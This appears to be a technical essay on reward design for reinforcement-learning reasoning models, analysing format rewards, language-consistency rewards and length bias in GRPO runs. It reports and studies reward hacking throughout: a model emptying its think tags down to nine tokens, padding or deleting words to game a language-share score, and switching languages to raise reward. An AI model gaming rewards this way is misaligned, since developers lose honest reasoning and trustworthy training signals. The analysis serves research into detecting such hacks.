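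When developers reward brevity, a model gains more reward by reasoning inside the answer tags. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) deals with hybrid models, which are supposed to skip the reasoning on easy questions. If training rewards the tokens that mark a response as "non-thinking", a model can write those tokens and then reason anyway. A single cap on the length of non-thinking responses catches this poorly, because a low cap flags nearly every non-thinking response to a hard question and a high cap misses nearly all the disguised reasoning on easy ones.

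### A collapse to nine tokens

The most complete case of empty tags comes from Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They gave Qwen3-8B, which could already reason before answering, a research goal and two ideas, and trained it to predict which idea had done better on a benchmark. The model gained 3 points for a correct prediction and lost 3 for a wrong one. It also gained or lost half a point each for the think tags and the label "Answer:".

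As training approached step 24,000, the responses grew very long and the reward fell sharply. The length then dropped to 9 tokens and stayed there, while the reward returned to its earlier level. The model was writing only what it needed for the format reward and the prediction.

Mule and colleagues call this a clear case of reward hacking. The half-point for tags with no reasoning between them certainly is one. The disappearance of the reasoning is closer to a side effect, because the larger part of the reward never depended on it. Reasoning may not even have helped with this task. When the team fine-tuned the same model to output only the label, it got 77.1% of the test pairs right, more than any version trained to reason. (Chance is about 25%, since a pair counts only if the model picks the same correct idea in both orders.)

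The team then penalised responses shorter than 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty. In response, the model repeated three or four sentences before its prediction. Fine-tuning on examples of coherent reasoning before reinforcement learning did preserve it, with accuracy at 71.4%, but only with one of the two algorithms they tried. Under the other, Dr. GRPO, the reasoning shrank again, sometimes to the claim that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

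### Text after the closing tag

*Ring-Zero* directly compares a loose format rule with a strict one. Tang and colleagues ran the comparison on their 104-billion-parameter model, not the trillion-parameter one. Format A required a think block and allowed anything after it, much like TRL's ready-made check. Format B required a think block followed by an answer block, and the response had to end right after the closing answer tag. A response that didn't stop properly got no credit.

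Under Format A, responses quickly became longer while the reward stayed flat. The team read the responses and found endless garbled text after the answer. Format B prevented this, and the team used it for every later stage.

The garbled text brought no extra reward, so it seems better described as a training artifact that the loose format rule allowed than as the exploit Tang and colleagues call it. A response's advantage applies to all its tokens, including those after a correct answer, and *Ring-Zero*'s first training stage summed the loss over all tokens without dividing by length, which favours longer responses. If the comparison used the same loss, a correct answer followed by 1,000 tokens of garbage would have reinforced the garbage along with the solution. Under Format B, a response had to stop to earn the reward, so one that ran on could no longer get a positive advantage for its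 correct answer.

### Open R1's attempts to tune the reward

Hugging Face's Open R1 team had the opposite problem, a format rule that was too strict. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with a check that required line breaks in exact places, and the model never learned to pass it. Team member lewtun (2025) describes the runs in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, a public log from April 2025.

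GRPO can only reinforce behavior that the model already produces sometimes. Suppose one response in 1,000 has the exact layout. Only 1.6% of groups of 16 will then contain such a response. In the other groups, the format reward is 0 for all 16 responses, so it has no effect.

The team added a softer reward, which did not require the response to start with a think tag or to have the line breaks. The model could now get some reward for coming close to the strict layout, and it soon learned that layout as well. But when the format reward had the same weight as the accuracy reward, training became unstable. A few days later lewtun reported that weights of about 0.25 to 0.5 worked well. By then the team was also recommending removing the KL penalty and leaving truncated responses out of the loss to make training more stable, so the lower weight may not fully explain the improvement.

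The new range wasn't fully reliable either. One run on problems of medium difficulty never learned the format and then seems to have drifted into very long responses. lewtun concluded that the right weight is hard to guess in advance and that 0.5 is probably the better default. The earlier calculation suggests one reason the weight is hard to guess. Its effect depends on how many groups contain both right and wrong answers, which changes with the problems and as the model improves.

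The log also includes a test of Dr. GRPO, which made little difference to the rewards. The test doesn't show whether dropping the division would curb the format reward, because it came before the softer rule, when the model was earning almost no format reward.

### A check that no response could pass

Open R1 also had a format reward that stayed at zero because of a bug. In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models and RL format reward*, lewtun (2025) wondered why DeepSeek's distilled models, smaller models fine-tuned on R1's outputs, failed to learn a reward that ordinary Qwen and Llama models learned almost at once.

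The chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the single text a model reads, made the check impossible to pass. DeepSeek's template ends the prompt with an opening think tag, so the model's response contains only the closing tag, and a check of the response alone never finds the opening one. The template also deletes the reasoning from a finished response when it formats the conversation again.

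One fix was to add the missing tag to each response before checking it. The team also let users supply their own template. Ending the prompt with an opening think tag is good practice as long as the check accounts for it. Xie and colleagues recommend it because it makes the layout much easier for a base model to follow.

This kind of bug is easy to overlook because the model keeps learning from the accuracy reward even if every response gets 0 for format. A format reward that stays at 0 doesn't prove there is a bug, though. When another member of the team trained SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct with a warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, the model learned both to answer correctly and to follow the format. Without the warm-up, it learned to answer correctly sooner, but its format reward stayed at 0. A quick way to tell the two cases apart is to write a correctly formatted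 response by hand and run it through the same code, since a score of 0 would mean the format check is wrong.

### Do models need a format reward?

Zeng and colleagues argue in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that strict format rules can harm training. They compared their usual reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with a version that gave −1 to any response without a boxed answer. Llama-3.1-8B, which followed instructions poorly at first, wrote longer and longer responses without improving and then collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B used the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

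They attribute the weaker model's result to the penalty punishing correct solutions that lack a box. Suppose 12 of 16 responses have no box and score −1, though 3 of them are correct, while the other 4 have boxed but wrong answers and score 0. GRPO gives the four boxed wrong answers an advantage of +1.73 each and the three correct ones −0.58. DeepSeek's additive reward is less harsh. If it gave its format point for the box, the three correct answers and the four boxed wrong ones would all get +1.13. So the experiment is strong evidence against a heavy penalty on a weak base model, but weaker evidence against a small bonus. The explanation also doesn't account for Qwen2.5-7B's decline, since that model was already using the box.

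Hu and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero learned the layout even without a format reward. Their grading program read the answer only from inside the answer tags, so a response without them scored 0. The prompt also included an instruction to use the tags and ended with an opening think tag. The base model already produced correctly formatted responses with high probability, and their share rose quickly during training.

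A model can hack even a minimal reward by exploiting a flaw in the answer matcher, although Hu and colleagues conclude that such a reward leaves no room for hacking. They also conclude that a minimal reward is the best design, but that may depend on the base model. They used Qwen2.5, and Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions well. A base model that rarely writes the tags would get very little reward under the same rule.

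At the other extreme, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on mathematics without checking the answers. One version received a reward only for format. A second also received a length reward, which rises until a response reaches half the maximum length and then falls. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three mathematics benchmarks.

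| Starting model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B (from Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mathstral-7B (from Mistral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

The format reward in this experiment used SymPy, the algebra software mentioned earlier, to check whether a response contained a valid mathematical answer. It did not check for think tags. A model that can already do much of the mathematics but writes its answers badly can gain a lot from such a reward. On MATH-500, format training raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses in a valid format from 87.3% to 96.3%, and the share of correct answers from 61.7% to 70.1%. The two gains are close, but formatting could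 account for all of the improvement in correctness only if almost every newly valid answer were correct. Responses also became shorter, which may have helped.

Xin and colleagues found that the format-only run kept pace with the correctness run for about 15 steps, which covered roughly 85% of the total improvement, and then levelled off. Format alone gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about nine-tenths of the gain from the correctness reward, but gave the Mistral model less than half. The format-and-length version beat the correctness reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but more than half of its lead comes from two extra problems on AIME 2024. Xin and colleagues expect little benefit for a base model without strong latent ability. In another test, covered in the section on reading training logs, accuracy collapsed under a format-only reward.

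If accuracy jumps in the first few steps of an open reproduction's training, the model may only have learned to state its answers in a form the grading program can read. Testing both the base model and the trained model with an evaluation that accepts answers in any readable form would show how much of the jump remains.

### Adding format or requiring it

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow once the way a run uses format is clear. DeepSeek added the format reward to the accuracy reward. Hu and colleagues in effect multiplied them:

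$$r_{\text{added}} = r_{\text{accuracy}} + w\, r_{\text{format}} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{required}} = r_{\text{accuracy}} \times r_{\text{format}}$$

If the reward requires correct format as well as a right answer, the group of 16 wrong answers has no effect on training, because every response scores 0, even one with correct tags and nothing inside them. In the mixed group from the first table, the two responses with both a right answer and correct tags get an advantage of +2.65 each, and the other fourteen get −0.38. Two of those fourteen have right answers but no tags, so the requirement also penalizes correct solutions in the wrong format.

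Requiring the tags for any reward works poorly when the model rarely uses them. Suppose a weak base model answers correctly 5% of the time and uses the tags 5% of the time, independently. Only 0.25% of its responses do both, and about 4% of groups of 16 contain such a response. If the format reward is added separately instead, about 81% of groups have some variation in score, though often only because some responses use the tags and others don't. The model can therefore learn the tags before it can solve the problems, but it may learn little else.

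Some tasks enforce the format without a separate reward. *InftyThink+* (2026) trains a model to reason in rounds. After each round, a program splits the output into reasoning and a summary and uses these to build the next prompt. If the model breaks the format, the program can't continue and the model never reaches a final answer. The paper argues that a separate format reward would be largely redundant and might push the model towards matching the template instead of reasoning better.

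As a compromise, TorchRL's Countdown reward gives 0.1 for layout only when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer can therefore never tie with a right one, which can happen under DeepSeek's equal weights. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the reward behaves like any other added format reward.

A requirement seems the better choice for a base model that already produces the layout most of the time. The model then earns nothing for layout alone, and the requirement can include proper stopping, as Format B did. A weaker model probably needs a small added reward and a tolerant check at first, and the developer could drop the added reward once nearly all responses comply. Neither design guarantees any reasoning between the tags. In the nine-token run, a correct prediction after an empty think block would have earned full marks under a requirement too.

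## Keeping the reasoning in one language

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single reasoning trace. Its reward did not depend on language. DeepSeek had trained the base model mostly on Chinese and English text, which *DeepSeek-R1* names as a possible cause of the mixing. Every reinforcement-learning question was in Chinese or English, and DeepSeek saw mixing particularly when a run used questions in more than one language.

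This explains which languages appear, but not whether mixing them helps the model. If mixing is a side effect, removing it shouldn't reduce accuracy. If it is a useful strategy, accuracy should fall without it, and mixed responses should be more accurate than single-language responses to the same question. Mixing would be a hack if it earned undeserved reward, for example by causing the answer matcher to accept wrong answers. DeepSeek reports nothing like this in R1-Zero.

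### DeepSeek's language reward

When it trained R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words in the reasoning}}{\text{number of words in the reasoning}}$$

DeepSeek added this share directly to the rest of the reward. A correct answer in the right layout, with 60% of its reasoning in the target language, scores 1 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.6. A wrong answer in the right layout, with all of its reasoning in the target language, scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The correct answer scores higher unless its reasoning contains no target-language words, when the two tie.

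The effect on training depends on the other responses in the group. In the table, every response has the right layout, and "mixed" means 60% of the words are in the target language.

| Group of 16 | Response | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 12 wrong | Right, one language | 2 | 3.0 | +1.99 |
| | Right, mixed | 2 | 2.6 | +1.15 |
| | Wrong, one language | 6 | 2.0 | −0.10 |
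| | Wrong, mixed | 6 | 1.6 | −0.94 |
| All right | One language | 8 | 3.0 | +1.00 |
| | Mixed | 8 | 2.6 | −1.00 |
| All wrong | One language | 8 | 2.0 | +1.00 |
| | Mixed | 8 | 1.6 | −1.00 |

When the group contains both right and wrong answers, correctness still matters most. When every answer is right, GRPO makes the solutions that mix languages less likely, which is reasonable if the developer wants the model to choose the most readable of several good solutions. When every answer is wrong, GRPO reinforces a wrong answer for being in one language.

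As with the format reward, a smaller weight makes no difference in the last two groups. The size of the language difference doesn't matter either. If half of the traces had 98% target-language words and the other half 96%, the advantages would still be +1 and −1.

The language reward also keeps affecting training for longer than the format reward, because sixteen long traces rarely have exactly the same share of target-language words unless all of them reach 100%. Late in training, when the model gets many questions right every time, small differences in wording can therefore supply much of the training signal. Discarding those questions, as *DAPO* does, would prevent this.

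### What the reward cost in DeepSeek's test

DeepSeek tested the language reward on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of its distilled models. Language consistency gradually got worse during reinforcement learning without the reward, but stayed stable with it. Both runs scored about the same on the mathematics benchmark, and the run with the reward scored slightly lower on the coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding score because people find the output more readable.

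The mathematics result suggests that language mixing was mostly a side effect in that domain, since removing it didn't noticeably hurt performance. The small loss in coding is harder to interpret, because mixing may have helped the model write programs, or the extra term may have diverted some of the training from correctness to wording. The test also used a small model that had already learned from R1's cleaned-up traces, so it doesn't directly show what mixing did for R1-Zero.

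### Does mixing help the model reason?

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) argues that mixing languages is a useful strategy. It starts from the claim that discouraging mixing made R1 less accurate, though DeepSeek reported only a slight loss, and only in coding. The main experiments tested QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, on Chinese and English versions of MATH-500.

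The model mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese questions but in only 0.6% of its responses to English ones, so almost all of the mixing was English appearing in Chinese reasoning. Many of the switches were short and practical. In one Chinese solution, the model used the English word "undefined" for division by zero, which is a single token, while the two usual Chinese terms take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. The model also used English for names of theorems and for stock phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes it changed language completely when it was stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

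To test whether the switches helped, the team blocked English words while the model answered Chinese questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction raised accuracy on 118 fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. The team thinks the model reasons better in Chinese on these problems but still switches to English out of habit.

The drop in accuracy on MATH-500 is the best evidence that mixing languages can be useful, but it may overstate the benefit. Blocking words forces the model to continue with text it would not otherwise have written, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could lower accuracy. A fairer comparison, closer to what DeepSeek did, would train one model to stay in Chinese and another without that constraint.

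The team also tested individual switches by blocking or forcing a change of language at one point and letting the model finish its response. In 79% of the 2,144 MATH-500 test cases, the switch made no difference to whether the final answer was correct. It helped in 11% and did harm in 10%. Some of these switches were artificial, placed where the model was undecided between the two languages, but the near balance between help and harm still makes it hard to call the mixing a well-chosen strategy. A small classifier trained to predict which switches would help raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the entrance-examination problems, though the gains varied considerably between random splits of the data.

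In saved checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the share of mixed-language responses to English questions rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. Mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones at the first four checkpoints, for example 0.66 against 0.41 at step 600. At step 1,200 they scored lower, 0.56 against 0.61. The samples were probably small, because all the published percentages are multiples of 1/64.

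If responses that mix languages are correct more often, GRPO will make mixing more common even if it doesn't improve accuracy. A stray Chinese phrase in a correct response is reinforced along with the good reasoning elsewhere in the trace. Longer traces, for instance, have more places to switch languages, so if they are also correct more often, mixing will increase along with length. The checkpoints show how training could increase mixing, but not whether mixing causes the higher scores.

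Xie and colleagues, who trained a model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, had concluded the opposite, that mixing languages harms reasoning. Li and colleagues object that this finding rests on a single set of logic puzzles. Their own tests are limited to mathematics.

One of Li and colleagues' measurements also seems to contradict DeepSeek. On Chinese questions, R1 mixed languages in 27.1% of its responses and R1-Zero in only 10.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that their sampling method may be responsible, since they always took the most probable next token. The comparison also depends on the measure used. R1 switched languages more often than R1-Zero (4.39 times per problem, compared with 0.21), but a smaller share of its tokens was in the other language (0.38%, compared with 0.82%). DeepSeek's reward depends on the share of words in the target language, not the number of switches, so a 1,000-word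 Chinese trace with 20 separate English words still scores 0.98.

### Switching to the stronger language

Keeping the reasoning in one language hurts performance much more when the model is weak in that language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), first published as *Cross-lingual Collapse*, describes training small instruction-tuned models on translated versions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reward depended only on the final answer.

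In the clearest case, the team wanted Llama-3.2-3B, a model from Meta, to reason in Ukrainian. Between about steps 100 and 250, the model switched almost entirely to English as its accuracy rose sharply. By the end, its accuracy on the Ukrainian problems rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words fell from 82.9% to 0.3%.

The team tried several ways to keep the reasoning in Ukrainian:

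| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Ukrainian words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 70.9 | 0.3 |
| Added reward: half the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5 | 81.6 |
| Added reward: 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1 | 85.0 |
| Mostly English responses discarded and replaced | 63.8 | 88.0 |
| Less random sampling (temperature 0.8 instead of 1.0) | 65.6 | 81.2 |
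| Training problems in Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English | 63.5 | 79.6 |

All of these methods worked, but they also lowered accuracy. With the reward closest to DeepSeek's, in the second row, the model kept only about half of its original gain. Less random sampling worked surprisingly well without a language reward, probably because the model rarely produced English, which left GRPO little English to reinforce. But it may also keep the model from finding other useful approaches.

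Whether the switch to English is a hack depends on what the training was for. If the developer wants only correct answers, reasoning in English is a legitimate way to reach them. This team wanted reasoning in Ukrainian, and the model raised its reward by dropping that part of the task. The Ukrainian run is therefore closer to reward hacking than anything DeepSeek describes in R1-Zero, which only mixed the two languages.

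A model could become more accurate without getting better at reasoning in the language of the questions. The team also trained OLMo-2-7B, a mainly English model, on Chinese problems. The share of test problems it could solve in both English and Chinese rose from 46.4% to 79.7%, and the share it could solve only in English fell from 35.8% to 9.9%. But after training, its reasoning contained almost no Chinese. The model had apparently learned to apply its existing English skills to Chinese questions.

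Two multilingual models, from the Llama and Qwen families, kept more than 92% of their words in the target language when the team trained them on Chinese or Japanese problems. That fits DeepSeek's small losses, since its base model was strong in both Chinese and English and switching between them would have helped it less. But when the team trained a small Qwen model on Korean problems, the result depended on their difficulty. The model used 94.0% Korean words after training on GSM8K problems, but only 14.5% when the training set also included harder ones.

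R1 itself may reason and even answer in English when a question is in a language other than Chinese or English. DeepSeek lists this as a limitation. The language reward could hardly have prevented it, because none of the training questions were in other languages.

### Gaming the share of words

A model can raise its share of target-language words without making its reasoning more readable. Suppose 300 of the 500 words in a trace are in the target language, for a score of 0.6. If the model keeps the other 200 words and adds 500 words of filler in the target language, the score rises to 800/1,000 = 0.8. Adding 1,500 words instead raises it to 0.9.

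Instead of padding, the model could more efficiently get a perfect score by leaving out the 200 foreign words, along with whatever reasoning they contained. It could also write one short sentence in the target language and then guess. On a question the model can't solve, that earns as much as a careful attempt in one language and more than a careful attempt in two. The language reward could therefore encourage the same kind of empty reasoning as a format reward.

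The fixed bonus in the Ukrainian experiments applies only to responses with more than ten tokens outside their formulas, a rule meant to avoid very short replies in the right language. Ten tokens is a low threshold, and the rule does not prevent padding. But because the bonus is fixed, adding filler does not increase it once half of the response's words are in the target language.

Neither DeepSeek's account of its ablation nor the paper on the Ukrainian runs describes a model that padded its reasoning to earn the language reward. A stable consistency score can't rule out padding, since padding would raise the score. A developer would need to compare the score with response length and the number of foreign words. If the score rises while the number of foreign words stays the same, the model is adding words in the target language instead of removing foreign ones.

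The word count is another possible source of error. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces could count a whole Chinese sentence as one word. An English trace containing several Chinese sentences would then seem almost entirely English. A model that learned to exploit this bug by putting its Chinese into long unbroken sentences would be hacking the reward.

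### Cleaning the training examples

DeepSeek also tried to remove mixed language from the examples it used for fine-tuning. R1's training began with a few thousand rewritten traces, called the cold-start data. To produce them, DeepSeek filtered R1-Zero's responses for language mixing and repetition, then instructed DeepSeek-V3 to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. Human annotators checked the results. DeepSeek later discarded traces with mixed languages when it built the set of about 600,000 reasoning examples.

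Filtering is simpler, but it removes a question from the data if all of its correct solutions mix languages. Translation can keep such a question, but it may change the reasoning, and the translated trace is no longer the text the model generated to reach its answer. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential beyond what human ways of reasoning allow.

Clean examples help at first, but their effect can fade. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had learned from such examples, yet its language consistency still declined when DeepSeek trained it further using reinforcement learning without a language reward. This is probably why DeepSeek also kept the language reward in R1's final stage.

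A developer could instead stop after fine-tuning. In the Korean experiments, this preserved the language but missed much of the gain in accuracy. The team fine-tuned the small Qwen model on translated solutions to both the easy and the hard problems. The model then used 94.5% Korean words on MATH-500 and got 30.9% of the problems right. After reinforcement learning on the same problems, it got 46.7% right but used only 2.1% Korean words.

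### Reasoning that is hard to read in any language

Translation can't help if the text makes no sense. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, from October 2025, reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters in their reasoning before giving a coherent final answer. Among the 14 models in the study, Anthropic's Claude models produced reasoning that was notably easier to read. This is partly a safety concern, because people can monitor a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour only if they can follow it.

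A later rerun casts doubt on how much of the nonsense came from the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes running the study's code again on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, changing only the company whose servers ran R1. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original study. Both companies apparently ran the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference.

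Much of R1's apparent illegibility may therefore come from the software or settings used to run the model, rather than from anything R1 learned from its reward. The rerun covered only R1, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of R1-Zero and QwQ. Unstable training can also produce gibberish (see the section on reading training logs).

### How Ring-Zero measured readability

*Ring-Zero*'s reward had no language term, but Tang and colleagues wanted readable reasoning. They found that their 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to produce well-structured reasoning, while their trillion-parameter model began to divide its work into numbered steps without such a reward.

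To measure comprehensibility, Tang and colleagues compared their model's traces on all 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 with those of GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B. A language model was given two traces for the same problem in random order and chose the clearer one or declared a tie. Its instructions were to consider whether each step followed from the last, whether the trace explained the reasons for each result, and whether it contained invented facts or unsupported claims, but to ignore length and whether the final answer was correct. Tang and colleagues report that their model clearly beat all four.

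The judge's instructions don't mention language mixing, so these wins aren't evidence that the model kept to one language. A judge that reads both English and Chinese may easily follow a switch that would confuse an English-speaking reader. The judge may also favour numbered steps because they look tidy.

A second test measured whether weaker models could learn from the traces. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 100,000 of them, and it scored 78.4, compared with 72.6 for the version DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples from R1. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the corresponding scores were 74.5 and 70.0. Such gains are harder to achieve with tidy formatting alone, but the test measures how useful the traces are for training, not how easy they are to read. The traces also came from a stronger model than R1, which could explain some of the improvement.

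Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, likewise propose to assess reasoning by how well weaker models can use it. Their approach suits cases where a small, cheap model monitors a larger one or learns from it. But a bilingual monitor might follow a trace that mixes languages, so a high score would not show that people can read the trace. DeepSeek added the language reward to make traces readable for people.

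## Telling useful length growth from padding

A graph in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the average length of R1-Zero's responses to the training questions rising steadily throughout training, while its accuracy on AIME also rose. Because the reward did not depend on length, DeepSeek interprets this growth as the model learning to use "more thinking time". The longer responses contained more checking and more alternative approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common.

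Length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens. This suggests that at least some of the extra length was useful, although part of the accuracy gain may come from responses that the old limit would have cut off. Averages can't show how much of the growth was necessary, and DeepSeek acknowledges that even the finished R1 sometimes overthinks simple questions.

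Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned this reading in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They gave DeepSeek's base model 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's responses contained self-reflection more often, but those that did were not necessarily more accurate. They also argued that part of the growth in length could come from the loss formula.

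### How the loss formula can lengthen wrong answers

In the standard form of GRPO, the algorithm averages the loss over each response's own tokens before it averages over the group. Leaving out the clip and the KL penalty, the objective is

$$J = \frac{J_1 + J_2 + \dots + J_G}{G}, \qquad J_i = \frac{A_i}{L_i}\,\big(\rho_{i,1} + \rho_{i,2} + \dots + \rho_{i,L_i}\big)$$

where *G* is the number of responses in the group and *L*ᵢ is the length of response *i* in tokens. The division by *L*ᵢ spreads a response's advantage over its tokens, so each token in a long response gets a smaller share.

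In the earlier group with 4 right answers out of 16, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. That works out to −0.00058 per token for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and −0.000058 for one of 10,000 tokens. For right answers of the same lengths, the figures are +0.00173 and +0.000173. The formula therefore favours short responses among the right answers and long ones among the wrong answers. It penalises all wrong answers, but it penalises short ones more per token, so the wrong answers that remain tend to get longer.

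*RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias and tests where it comes from. Using a simpler fine-tuning method, it compares training on right answers alone with training on both right and wrong answers. Training on both produced longer outputs, as predicted.

The bias also appears in implementations of PPO. Liu and colleagues checked five public ones, including the code behind SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero, and found that all five divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text block has the same length.

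### Three ways to average

Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues' corrected version of GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also divides each response's loss by a constant, such as the length limit, instead of by the response's own length. *DAPO* divides the group's total loss by the group's total number of tokens.

*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods on Countdown and mathematics, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It computed the advantages the same way for each method, so only the averaging differed. In the table, *M* is the constant.

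| Averaging | Method | Weight of each token in response *i* | Token weight in a 1,000-token response relative to a 10,000-token one | Mean accuracy over four settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per response | GRPO | 1/(*G* × *L*ᵢ) | 10 to 1 | 68.0 |
| Per token | *DAPO* | 1/(*L*₁ + … + *L*_G) | 1 to 1 | 67.2 |
| By a constant | Dr. GRPO | 1/(*G* × *M*) | 1 to 1 | 66.2 |

Per-token averaging and division by a constant both give every token in a group the same weight. They differ in the overall size of the update, which shrinks under per-token averaging as responses get longer.

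The original GRPO averaging has the highest mean accuracy in this comparison, though the differences are small and mostly come from Countdown. He and colleagues explain that long responses give noisier updates, and dividing by length keeps them from dominating. Their own method, which averaged 69.1%, keeps each response's weight proportional to 1/*L*ᵢ but rescales the weights so they add up to the same total in every group. They call it unbiased, but the calculation treats response lengths as fixed. A token in a 10,000-token wrong answer still counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token wrong answer, so the method doesn't remove the effect Liu and colleagues describe.

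Liu and colleagues tested their correction, Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's division by length, on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. At first, responses got longer as the reward rose under both methods. Once the reward levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers, with similar accuracy overall. Responses therefore grew somewhat even without the division by length, and the division added further growth that did not help.

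*PrAg-PO* (2026) notes that most reinforcement-learning libraries, including TRL and verl, now use per-token averaging, so two runs labeled "GRPO" may have different length biases.

### Which formula DeepSeek used

Liu and colleagues attribute the division by length to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO. But the formulas in *DeepSeek-R1* and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) have no such division. They compare the probability of the whole response under the new and old models, rather than the probability of each token.

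Taken literally, this formula would give every token the full advantage, as Dr. GRPO does up to a constant. It would also be hard to use on long responses. If each token in a 10,000-token response became just 0.1% more likely, the whole response would become about 22,000 times as likely, far above the limit of 11 that DeepSeek's clip setting allows. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a low clip setting can cut off the gradients of many tokens, which suggests that the code worked token by token. The printed formula is probably shorthand, but it doesn't show whether the code divided by length. The length bias is therefore well documented in open training code but is only a possible explanation for R1-Zero's curve.

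DeepSeek describes another way an algorithm can affect length. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at every token, so the penalty adds up over a long response. If the penalty is 0.0001 per token, a 10,000-token response loses a full point, as much as the reward for a correct answer. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead, which DeepSeek suggests leaves responses freer to grow.

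### Length inertia in Ring-Zero

Tang and colleagues found that responses also got longer on questions that didn't need longer responses. They tracked simple questions that their 104-billion-parameter model answered perfectly at the first attempt, and the responses kept growing as training continued. They call this "length inertia".

In their explanation, the model learns that writing more is a safe way to collect reward. But a Ring-Zero response can earn at most 2 points, however long it is, and the model learns nothing from a question once all 16 responses solve it in the right layout. The extra length on solved questions must therefore have spread from habits learned on other questions. It is a side effect, since the reward doesn't depend on length, though the loss formula may have strengthened it.

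The measurement may also overstate the growth. If the team selected the solved questions separately for each batch, later selections would include harder questions that the model had just learned to solve, and these may need longer answers.

The team also compared length limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. With the higher limit, the average response was nearly twice as long but received only slightly more reward. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model lengthened its responses to all problems instead of using the extra space only for hard ones. The averages alone don't prove this, because much longer responses to the hard problems could also double the mean.

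### Why dividing by length can work both ways

Tang and colleagues blame length inertia on their first-stage loss, which sums over all tokens without dividing by length. Apart from a constant factor, this is the loss that Liu and colleagues recommend as the fix. In Ring-Zero's comparison, this loss made responses grow, while averaging over each response kept their length flat.

The two results are compatible if dividing by length weakens whatever the model learns from its long responses. Suppose a group has eight responses of 1,000 tokens and eight of 10,000, and half of the 16 are right, so each right response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If six of the long responses are right, the advantages add up to +4 for the long responses and −4 for the short ones. Without the division, the +4 applies to ten times as many tokens as the −4, so the long responses have much more influence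 and length tends to grow. With the division, the long and short responses have equal influence, which slows the growth. If only two of the long responses are right, the signs are reversed, and the division weakens the pressure against length instead.

Ring-Zero's base model began with short responses, so longer attempts were probably right more often. In Liu and colleagues' run, many of the long responses were probably failed attempts. Before choosing a formula, a developer could check which is true of the current model.

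Tang and colleagues used both formulas in turn. They let length grow in the first stage, then shortened the reasoning through self-distillation (training a model on its own edited output). For each question, they sampled several responses, kept the shortest correct one, and asked the model to remove redundant parts. They fine-tuned the original base model on the results, then resumed reinforcement learning with per-response averaging.

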